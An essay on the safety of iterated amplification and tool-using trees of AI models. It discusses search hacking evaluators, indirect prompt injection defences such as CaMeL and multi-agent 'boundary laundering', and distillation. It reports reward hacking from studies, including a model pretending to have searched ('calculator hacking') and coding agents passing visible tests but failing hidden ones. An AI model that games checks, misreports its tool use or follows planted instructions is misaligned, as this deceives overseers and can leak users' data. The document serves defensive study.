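Counting the candidates evaluated can also understate the selection pressure. A candidate made of 30 yes-or-no choices is one of about a billion. If the score shows whether each single change is an improvement, a program can settle the choices one at a time and find the best candidate in about 30 steps. A search with 30 logged evaluations may therefore have selected as strongly as one with a billion. Training by gradient descent gets much of its power from this kind of step-by-step feedback.

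Some evaluators can't be fooled in this way. A correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a search over a billion proofs returns a valid one or nothing. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo as an example of a system whose alignment depends on an exact score, because the rules of Go determine who won regardless of what its search and network output. He contrasted it with a Go network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, and that is trained, in an attempt to improve it, to produce its later conclusions right away. Without an outside score, the network's play is judged only by its own evaluations, and further rounds of training help only if those evaluations converge on good play. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people who did so would eventually reach good enough answers.

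Yudkowsky worried that a large enough tree might run a sort of evolution that selects candidates for the approval of the people in it. If a process much cleverer than its human judges is rewarded when they write down large numbers, he would by default expect it to find a way to hack them.

### Does search only move the problem?

People sometimes solve a problem through a flash of insight that nobody can break into steps. Christiano himself had suggested that a tree could imitate this by brute-force search, trying many of the ideas a person might propose and checking each one. He saw that this search is a powerful optimiser that may find an attack on whatever does the checking. But the checking process can be much larger than the search, so the approach depends on whether a tree can evaluate solutions securely, and whether that work can be divided among people who each see only a little.

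A critic in the same discussion doubted that brute force would achieve even this much, because the evaluators would need to order the solutions so that they looked at different ones and covered them all. That is difficult when a solution contains continuous quantities such as lengths or temperatures. Christiano said they could pick at random. For a finite set, the extra work is modest. With N possible solutions, N random picks miss about 37% of them, and 4.6 × N picks miss 1%.

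The critic also complained that brute force is hopelessly slow and gives up a safety advantage of more selective methods, which can check for danger along the way and avoid considering the worst candidates. Christiano answered that the amplified process doesn't have to be competitive on speed, because only a few nodes run at any time during training and the distilled model stands in for the others. On safety, he agreed that brute force only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely judging whether a solution is good.

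The answer about speed applies better to a tree of copies than to a tree with tools. A search made of a billion copies is mostly a definition of what the model should learn to output, but a search tool actually tries the billion candidates in a single call, and the evaluator has to deal with the winning candidate immediately.

They also disagreed about memory. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as how much of each product a factory should make, short-lived workers can each do a step and pass on a single table containing everything the next worker needs. The critic thought that nobody worries about hidden aims in such cases, because people understand the whole procedure. In creative science, a new researcher might need a week to take in what the others have done, and would be gone before adding anything. Christiano hoped to spread this knowledge across many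 nodes, and a branch of the tree that needed something from another could rerun that entire branch. He called it an open question whether this works.

The critic's last point matters most for tools. If the tree is in effect one large recursive program, it doesn't matter whether its individual members are aligned, as long as they carry out their steps faithfully. Safety then depends on whether search was the right method and whether its scoring function is good. The critic objected that amplification moves the alignment problem to the strategy for combining small computations into a big one, where it looks just as hard. In his next comment, Christiano answered the points about speed and memory but not this one.

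For calls that go to tools, I think the critic is right that the problem has moved. A solver has no good intentions that could carry over to the whole, so all of the safety has to come from what the nodes ask it and how they judge the result. It is less clear whether the problem is still as hard, because judging an answer is often easier than finding it. Christiano was hopeful for a similar reason. Suppose a search returns a program that secretly works against the people using it. The program has to compute how to subvert them, and a tree that can follow that computation step by step can detect the subversion. The tree may need searches of its own to do this, but only the smaller ones that the program carries out internally, so the checking isn't circular.

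### A larger evaluator

The simplest remedy is to put more effort into evaluating candidates than into searching for them. Carefully examining each of a billion candidates for an hour would take more than 100,000 years, so in practice a quick evaluator would score them all and a careful one would examine the highest-scoring ones.

In the example above, about ten candidates in the billion fool the quick evaluator, and all of them are at the top of the list, so the careful evaluator sees them first. If it rejects every one, the tree has lost ten hours and goes on to the best of the honest answers. If one in 100 of the candidates that fool the quick evaluator also fools the careful one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. The careful evaluator may have an excellent record on ordinary answers and still fail here, because the search has picked out the cases that are hardest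 to judge.

A bigger evaluator made of the same people may share their blind spots. Christiano hoped that a tree could be harder to fool than its members because no member sees the whole candidate. He defined the complexity of a query Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing queries at random in some ordinary, well-meaning way would come up with Q. This is roughly the number of bits of selection needed to find Q. If the simplest query that can manipulate a person has complexity kᴬ, and a tree can break every query into pieces with complexity below kᴬ, then no node receives a query that can manipulate the person answering it.

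Breaking up a query lowers its complexity if the resulting subquery could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of an inquiry into the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. In Christiano's calculation, if each query has N subqueries, a subquery is simpler than the original when nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). For 16 subqueries this limit is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from.

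He was sure that this was not yet the right definition. In the hotel example, pieces that reveal little about the original question are also less able to manipulate the node that reads them, but they make it harder for that node to notice what its answer is for. An evaluator built this way may be very hard to trick and still approve the fake reviews if it uses the wrong score.

### Looking back over the whole tree

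Ought proposed a command, "reflect", that would let nodes see how the parts fit together. A node that calls it would receive a pointer to a record of the entire tree of workspaces and could have other nodes analyze that record. They might report how much of the budget went to each kind of operation. One of Ought's sample queries asks whether any part of the computation explicitly searched a space of more than 10⁶ elements.

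Ought worried that every node might do its best in the context it sees, with no mistake visible anywhere, while the computation as a whole goes wrong. The "reflect" command is meant for this kind of failure. It gives a node a record of the computation, and if that record also covers the nodes above it, the node can find out what its answer is for. In Ought's example, a node works out from the record that its answer should be in square metres. In the same way, a node could learn that its list of numbers came from plans for misleading a hotel owner.

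Ought was doubtful about how well this would work. A record of a million workspaces is far too large for one person to read. If a node can read 100 of them in its 15 minutes, reading them all once takes 10,000 nodes and 2,500 hours, and someone still has to combine the findings. The tree would have to reason about a huge computation by combining small pieces of thinking, which is the same ability whose failures "reflect" is meant to catch. Ought called this a possible bootstrapping problem, because a tree that could already do this well could use the ability to repair itself, but a tree may not be able to reach that point.

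Tools add a simpler problem, which is that they can hide a large search. In a tree of copies, a search over a billion candidates leaves a billion workspaces. When a node hands the search to a solver, the record contains only one call and one reply, so the solver has to report what it did. Even an honest count may mislead, because 30 well-chosen steps can achieve as much as a billion guesses. The query about large searches would also have missed the problem at the hotel, which came from a list that fits on one page. There, it would be more useful to ask whether any step chose an action by maximising a score that the owner had never seen.

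### Knowing everything the search knows

Christiano's most ambitious remedy is a standard for evaluators that he called ascription universality. Informally, an evaluator A meets it if, for any sufficiently simple computation C that A has to judge, A knows everything C can reasonably be said to know.

Suppose a search produces a bookkeeping program that balances the accounts perfectly during audits but loses one invoice in a thousand at other times. To do this, the program must contain something that amounts to the belief that an audit is going on. An evaluator that only looks at audit results will approve the program. A universal evaluator would also have that belief and would know how the program uses it.

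The formal version treats beliefs as estimates of quantities and adds an outside judge. A is better informed than C if the judge, after learning facts about both sets of estimates, always expects the true values to match A's. If A gives a 20% chance of rain and C gives 70%, the judge accepts 20%. C will still sometimes be right by luck. But if C has a plan to trick A, the judge has no reason to expect it to work.

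This standard could fail in a search over a billion programs, since one of them may trick A by luck alone. Christiano proposed applying the standard to the search and its result together. A must then have as much information as the entire selection process, including why it selected the winning program.

The difficult part is how A could manage this. In one of Christiano's examples, a program predicts well because it simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. The program can be said to have beliefs about what Alice will do next, though nothing in its code mentions her. A would have to search for a translation between atoms and people. Christiano hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the program had been. He was more worried about programs that work for reasons nobody can connect to any familiar way of reasoning.

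Christiano thought that the alignment of iterated amplification depended largely on whether HCH meets the standard, and he called his definition preliminary. The definition leaves open what counts as a reasonable way to ascribe knowledge to a computation. It also depends on who the judge is. A process run by someone who knows no chemistry may look safe to a judge who knows none either, while a chemist would see an accident coming. When a reader objected to this dependence on the judge, Christiano agreed that he would expect a better definition to avoid it.

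The plan for keeping nodes secure can also make the standard harder to meet. Christiano did not expect a tree to meet it if its people had to handle inputs of any size and kind, because some of those inputs would make them behave badly. He therefore wanted to limit what each person sees. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a large input in full, such as a whole page they are translating. A tree that never shows anyone a whole page loses that knowledge, so it may be less well informed than a program that read the page.

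## Text and programs that carry other people's aims into the tree

The fourth premise, that tool outputs carry nobody else's aims into the tree, holds for a calculator but not for most web searches. Suppose a node searches for kitchen filters that remove lead from tap water. The search engine may rank pages only by how well they match the query, so it passes the test for a tool. But a filter company wrote the top result to sell its products.

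The page might contain exaggerated claims, in which case the node passes on a wrong answer while still trying to help. It might also contain text instructing any AI system that reads it to do something the user never asked for, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Replacing a copy that has no search access with a search engine removes the harmful aims the copy could have had, but it exposes the tree to the harmful aims of people who write web pages.

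### Attacks on one node and on a group

Christiano worked on a general version of this problem years before language models could browse the web. He defined an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop cooperating, for example to become dishonest or ignore its instructions. Security amplification means combining many corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

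Christiano's plan is to split queries until none is complex enough to contain an attack. Complexity is again k(Q) = −log μ(Q), which is high for queries that people would rarely think of by chance. The plan can work only if k⁰, the complexity of the "foundational" queries that are too simple to split further, is below kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If the splitting succeeds, an attack on the group has to be more complex than kᴬ. Christiano would then build a group out of such groups, and repeat this until no attack of feasible complexity was left.

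His rough limits for a careful person were 10⁸ random queries, which he felt safe with, and 10³⁰, which he felt unsafe with. These correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so the pieces should stay below about 27 bits.

In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no node has to read a sentence containing the phrase. One node gets a pointer to a list of words, other nodes each look at one word and answer questions about it, and together they work out what the sentence means. This works even if nobody knows which phrase is dangerous. In a harder version, the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase, so the nodes would also randomly vary their own wording to make themselves harder to steer. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't provide this security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

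Separating the words doesn't help against a convincing but wrong argument, because somebody has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested that nodes could ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises while all three stay behind pointers, and then ask whether that check was sound. An argument that stayed convincing at every level would still get past this method. He found it hard to construct a plausible example of one, and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as wrong.

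### Why a retrieved page gets around the scheme

Splitting limits what a node receives from its parent. By the time the question about filters reaches the bottom of the tree, it may be as simple as "What does this company say about lead?" The node types a few words into the search engine and gets back a page that no other node has split up, with all the complexity its writer gave it.

If pinning down each word takes one yes-or-no choice, a page of 500 words has a complexity of 500 bits. This overstates the danger of an ordinary page, since nobody chose its words to defeat a reader. Christiano also defined the complexity of a source that produces each query Q with probability η(Q). It is the largest value of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)), where μ(Q) is the probability of Q among ordinary queries, and it is roughly the number of bits of selection that separate the source from those queries. An attacker who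 draws a million ordinary messages, tries them all on a copy of the node and publishes the most effective one adds at most 20 bits. With 100 million tries, which a program could easily make, the limit is 27 bits. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt can add many more.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and then gave a final answer that showed no sign of it. The same criterion matters in a tree, where the parent usually sees only the reply.

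At 0.5%, one attempt in 200 works. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them at least ten to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If the contestants' advantage was 1,000, about one random query in 200,000 would contain an attack, which is much more common than the one in 10⁸ he was comfortable with. The comparison is very rough. The contestants knew exactly which action they had to cause, so their advantage may have been far larger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The contestants were also attacking language models, while Christiano had a careful, well-briefed person in mind. But the nodes in a real tree would be models, and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. The correlation between scores on a set of hard science questions and attack success was −0.31, which with so few models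 could easily be chance. Amplification therefore won't necessarily make a tree more secure by making it more capable.

The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Passing text on without reading it

Pointers offer a partial solution. In Ought's example, a node that has to summarise a book sees the first sentence and a pointer to the rest, and it can pass that pointer to another node without following it. The search engine could also return its results as pointers. The node that asked about filters would get a pointer to the company's page and pass it to a new node with the question "What percentage of lead does this filter remove?" Only the new node would read the page, and it would have no other task and no access to email or files.

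Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed much the same arrangement for AI assistants in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as a node refers to data by pointer.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address and sends the reminder to that address. It writes the whole program before any model reads the email, so nothing in the email can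 add a step.

In Willison's original proposal, planted text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL deals with this by running the program in a special interpreter. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or denies the call. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the system can ask them to approve it. Willison worries that people who have to approve everything will eventually approve without looking.

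Unlike CaMeL's planner, which cannot see what is behind a name, any node in Ought's scheme may decide to view what is behind a pointer, so the protection depends on the node's judgement.

### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 35 harmful goals that attackers pursue through planted text. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. Later reruns confirm the security but report a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares CaMeL with its own defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's defence. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026),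 in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

The benchmark also makes the defences look better than they are, because a recent model may resist its attacks without any defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of a selection of the original attacks worked, even with no defence. In newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks worked with no defence and 2.5% worked with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of the attacks but completed 90% of the tasks. Many companies would probably choose PromptArmor. In a tree that makes thousands of searches, though, the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may matter less than the fact that both defences let some attacks through.

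CaMeL leaves some tasks unfinished because the model behind it doesn't work well with it. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stayed secure but didn't finish the task. In 4,706 of them, it made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message, often just the text it had retrieved. A model that writes CaMeL's programs more reliably should avoid many of these failures.

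The remaining disadvantage is harder to remove, because a planner can't write steps in advance for findings it doesn't expect. It can write "find the author of this report, then list the author's other reports" without seeing the report, but it can't specify the steps for "read this report and follow up anything that looks odd". Amplification depends on requests of the second kind, since a node normally chooses its next subquestion after reading the last answer.

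The problem is worse when an agent has to navigate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with a branch for each situation that might come up, about 40 per program on average. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. When *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested the same system, none of its attacks succeeded, but on a separate set of 36 OSWorld tasks with no planted text, the system completed only three (8.3%). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is relative to an unprotected system, but the loss in performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the tasks.

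### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, whereas a tree has many. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a tree isn't secure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks the top agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One child agent reads the database and another sends messages. Somebody has planted an instruction in the database. The top agent and the database agent both treat it as data, and their plans don't change. But the top agent puts the summary, which includes the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent, which treats anything from its parent as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent's planner reads the planted text and adds a step that sends the applicants' details to an outsider.

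Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in any tree with at least two agents and one tool whose results can't be trusted. If an agent with that tool has a child, it can put the tool's result into the child's next instruction. If it has a parent, it can return the result to the parent, which can put it into a second request to the same agent. Either way, a stranger's text can change an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can combine their tools in these ways, as HCH nodes can.

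Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of named variables. The child's planner reads the message but never the contents of the variables. The interpreter blocks any request whose message depends on something a tool returned. In effect, multi-CaMeL requires Ought's pointers for all retrieved text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the 12.9%. Even without a defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might work on it.

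On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most of the drop therefore comes from planning in advance, and keeping strangers' text out of the instructions adds little to it, which is encouraging for a tree of capable nodes.

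### Programs that bring their own aims

A code interpreter has no aims of its own, but it will run a program written by someone who does. The "execute [P]" action in universal amplification runs P whether a node wrote it or found it on the web, and reusing published code is usually quicker than writing it. A published program might contain a loop that gives a language model an objective and carries out whatever the model suggests. The tree would then contain an agent with an objective that no node had chosen, running inside a component that passes the test for a tool.

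Such a program is also not bound by the limits that the tree puts on its nodes. One of Ought's workers has 15 minutes and sees a small part of the problem, but a program can run for a day and store everything it reads.

Pointers can make this worse. A node can use a pointer to pass a retrieved program to the interpreter without viewing it. The node then can't be misled by the program's text, but the interpreter still runs the program in full. "Run #1 and tell me the result" is also a very simple query, so Christiano's measure of complexity doesn't reveal the danger.

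CaMeL avoids this by letting the planner's program decide what to do and using retrieved text only as a value in that program. Some requests don't fit this rule, such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email". Foerster and colleagues point out that separating the two models works badly when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take. A plan that read each item on the list and called the matching tool would be running the list as a program, so whoever wrote the email would choose the actions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on designs that are openly limited in this way and gain their security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

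An attacker can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan by feeding it false information that leads it down the wrong branch. For example, if the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one could get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking what the agent sees against the page's code and against a second model, and built attacks that could get past each check.

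Running every program on a fresh machine with no network connection would stop the programs from acting directly on the world. But a program's author would still control what it prints, so the tree would have to treat the output as carefully as it treats a web page.

### Shared memory

In the cases so far, planted text has reached a node through the node's own search or through its parent. If the nodes share a memory, one node can save a page and thousands of others can read it.

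The competition results suggest how far an attack might then spread. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again, even against the Claude and GPT families. If 1,000 copies of one model read a stored page containing such an attack, around 500 might follow it. The true number would probably be lower, because the reruns repeated the same task and the nodes would be working on different ones. But it would be far higher than the 0.5% success rate suggests, since that rate includes all the failed attempts.

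Using different models for different nodes doesn't reliably prevent this. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who can defeat the strongest model in a mixed tree can therefore expect to defeat many of the others.

A cache of saved answers has the same weakness, and pointers increase it. Ought notes that if a node chose its action without looking behind a pointer, the system can reuse that action whatever the pointer leads to. Once a node has worked out how to find the length of one list, the tree can use the method for every list. This saves a lot of work, but a bad method would spread just as widely. In another of Ought's designs, every workspace stays open to revision, and changing an answer flags the workspaces that depend on it for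 review, so corrections can spread too, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

Labels like CaMeL's could follow text into a shared memory, so that a note saved from a stranger's website would still be marked as such when a node read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues recommend this in principle, but leave shared memory to future work. The labels also have to be right, which is difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a label when a line of the program doesn't run. Suppose a program changes a flag only for customers with a small bank balance. An unchanged flag then reveals a large balance, but the line that would have labelled the flag as secret never ran. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that its labels can't fail this way. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's policy checks turned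 off.

### Trading facts against risks

A tree could avoid all of this by never looking anything up, but Christiano explained that the tree's own security measures would make this a handicap. A tree that protects its nodes by never showing them a large input loses skills that need one, such as translation. After enough rounds, a group of French speakers may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary.

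He described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion or so most common queries. If such an overseer were still enough to build arbitrarily capable groups, a giant table of human answers could replace the people, and every node would be a tool. Nobody knows whether so small a core of simple questions is enough.

Such a tree would have to get the missing knowledge from outside, from dictionaries, experts or the web. Christiano accepted that using external facts means weighing their benefits against their risks. He thought his approach might have separated this problem from that of training the agent, but had not removed it. In a tree with search, the more finely the designers split questions to protect the nodes, the less the nodes know and the more they have to look up, and each lookup can bring in a stranger's text.

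The risk is much smaller when a lookup needs to return very little information. Suppose a quarantined model reads a page about solubility and may return only a whole number of grams between 0 and 5,000. Whoever wrote the page then has 5,001 possible messages, or about 12 bits, which is well below the 27 bits Christiano was comfortable with. An instruction can't get through, but a false number can, and a node could compare several independent sources to catch it. This method would be useless for a node that needs to understand a long argument about economic policy, because the lookup would have to return the argument itself.

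## What training on a tool-using tree does to the next model

The safeguards described so far are all parts of the tree. The fifth premise is that the tools' harmless role survives distillation into the next model, which depends first on what that model learns to copy.

Suppose the tree answers the salt and sugar question with a solubility table and a calculator. If the training data include these calls, the new model can learn to look up the figures and enter the division into a calculator that anyone can check. If the data contain only the question and the tree's final reply, the new model has to produce "about six times" by itself, relying only on weights that have learned to give the answers a calculator would give.

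### Imitating a pocket calculator

Yudkowsky argued that imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it. His example was that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because this takes all the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. A model that has to reproduce a tool's outputs must therefore either acquire the tool's abilities or rely on something that works on its training examples.

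There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model trained on a million of their products has covered about 1.2% of them. Testing it on those same products won't show whether it learned long multiplication or a mixture of memorised products and rough rules that usually gets the first few digits right.

The change matters most for tools that the tree uses as judges, such as a proof checker. If the next model judges proofs itself instead of running the checker, it may accept a tiny share of bad ones. Ordinary testing could easily miss these, but a large enough search would find them, as with any fallible evaluator.

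If a model learns facts from the tree's search results, those facts go out of date and are no longer tied to their sources. A node in the tree can see that a claim about water filters came from the company selling them, but the next model may repeat the claim without any record of its source.

A model trained only to match a calculator's outputs would still pass the test for a tool, since its trainers didn't look at what the answers led to. But nobody can read its weights the way they could read the calculator's code. In a distilled model, the same weights also hold everything else it learned, some of which may not pass the test.

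### What the 2018 experiments did with their lookups

The early experiments on iterated amplification produced a model of this second kind, although they were not about tools. In each of the five tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave a model X a block of data and asked questions about it. One task was the permutation problem. In the others, X had to:

- work out the value of a variable from 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)
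- find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links
- find the label of the cluster that contains a given point
- add up a function over all the strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`

In the last task, the function gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits, and a star stands for either digit. H, the algorithm that played the human's part, replaces the first star with 0 and asks X for the sum, does the same with 1, and adds the two answers. When no stars are left, H looks up the value. The pattern above has four stars, so the whole decomposition would take 16 lookups and 15 additions, while the trained X gives the total in one step.

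H also used lookups to check X's work. To find the distance between two points in the network, it first looked up whether they were directly linked. If not, it asked X for the first point on the route and looked up whether a link led there. If there was no such link, H returned a question mark. Otherwise, it asked X for the remaining distance and added one.

These exact lookups are the closest thing to a tool in the experiments, but X never learned to make them. It received the whole block of data and trained on questions and final answers, so it had to learn its own way to pick out the relevant entries.

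X still learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was only to match that model with less information. The researchers pretended not to know the direct solutions. X needed about twice the computation per question, because producing each training answer took three to ten calls to both X and the model that imitated H. X was always a little less accurate than the group it learned from.

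So a model can absorb a perfect lookup with a small loss of accuracy, at least on toy problems. The experiments tested little else about tools. The lookups had no side effects and never returned a mistake or a stranger's text, and a fixed algorithm decided when to use them. X also learned without a reward, whereas Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to train X to maximise a reward derived from the group's judgements.

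### Teaching a small model to make the calls

More recent work shows how to keep the tool. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, had a model with 32 billion parameters answer questions using Python and a copy of Wikipedia. They then trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the transcripts. Each step of a transcript has a thought r, an action a, such as a piece of code, and an observation o, which is whatever the tool returned. For a question x, training minimises

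−Σₜ log p(rₜ, aₜ | x, everything before step t).

The student's input includes the tools' outputs, but the loss doesn't. The student therefore learns what to ask a tool and what to do next, and is never penalised for failing to predict what the tool will return.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on the teacher's written reasoning without tools, with and without retrieved documents added to the question. These are average scores on eight sets of factual and mathematical questions:

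| Student's parameters | Written reasoning | Written reasoning with documents | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 |

Learning to call the tools worked better at every model size, with some exceptions, which supports keeping them. On one set of college-level mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 54.0 with tools and 61.8 without. Some of those problems require manipulating formulas, and calculation doesn't help much with that.

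Students can also drift away from using a tool. Kang and colleagues tried to improve the teacher's transcripts by starting each one with the opening line of an ordinary written solution. Average scores went up, but the students made fewer searches, even though nobody had told them to. The researchers suggest that the new openings encouraged students to state facts from memory, which made them more likely to invent some.

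A stranger's text can also influence the student even when the tool's output is left out of the training loss. If a web page contains a planted instruction and the teacher follows it, the loss excludes the page's words but includes the teacher's next action, so the student learns to follow such instructions. Kang and colleagues discarded transcripts with wrong final answers, which wouldn't catch an attack that leaves the answer correct. The problem hardly arises in their experiment, because their Wikipedia copy was from 2018 and their teacher had no email account, but it would arise in a tree with access to the live web.

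### Imitation and reward

Training by imitation makes the new model more likely to make the calls the tree made. Yudkowsky saw the appeal of this, since an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. But he asked how quickly this guarantee disappears as the copy gets worse. He thought a copy of Christiano that was a few IQ points duller and otherwise identical would be fairly safe, but that a copy only good enough to fool a human judge could have any property the judge couldn't detect. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation.

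Training by reward strengthens whatever tool calls tend to come before a high score, even if the tree wouldn't use the tool that way. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and, to encourage research, 0.2 points for opening a browser. If it can already do a certain kind of sum with 95% accuracy, answering directly earns 0.95 points on average, while opening the browser needlessly first earns 1.15. A model that imitates honest nodes would have no reason to do this. Training on this reward gives the model a habit of opening the browser even when that doesn't help the user, although the browser itself hasn't changed.

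Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 as a new form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. The model used the browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched. An OpenAI passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. A forum quotation is weak evidence for the cause, but the behaviour is better documented. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on a later model, lists using the calculator to avoid citations among the deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1.

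Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues also tried to predict how often it would do this by having it write new replies to old conversations. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They think the error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Imperfect copies of stateful tools could be one source of such differences, so a model's tool use may be especially hard to test in advance.

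A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is low for a single conversation, but in a tree of 10,000 nodes that each failed independently at this rate, the chance of at least one such reply would be 97%.

Rewarding only the final answer removes the incentive for pointless calls. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use a code interpreter. They first replaced hand calculations in worked solutions with code and its output, then had the model imitate these solutions. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 40.9%. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the score rose to 67.0%. Reinforcement learning without the interpreter reached 40.0%, with more than twice as many training steps.

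In the second stage, nobody specified when the model should write code. By the end, it did so for about 98% of the questions, and its programs were nearly five times as long as before. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that runs without errors, partly to reduce reward hacking, since a model could earn that reward every time with a program that just prints the number 1. *CoRT* (2025) describes a similar method for smaller models but adds a reward for code execution to the reward for accuracy.

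Reward can also produce habits that people want. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen and Liu (2025) combined imitation and reinforcement learning on a wide range of reasoning and planning tasks. Average accuracy on 37 test tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%, and the model started using code to check its own answers. Gains of this size make it unlikely that developers will train by imitation alone. But training strengthens any habit that raises the score, whether useful or harmful, so builders have to make sure that the score rewards only what they want.

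### Passing the visible tests

Mathematics answers are easy to mark, but most programming work has no single correct answer, so it is usually scored with a set of tests. The program that runs the tests is a tool. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents exploit that program. Its 30 tasks range from a small program for reading data files, with about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

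For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check combinations of features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The reward hacking gap is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

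Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were very different. The pass rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under each of three search strategies. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size was only a rough predictor. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap.

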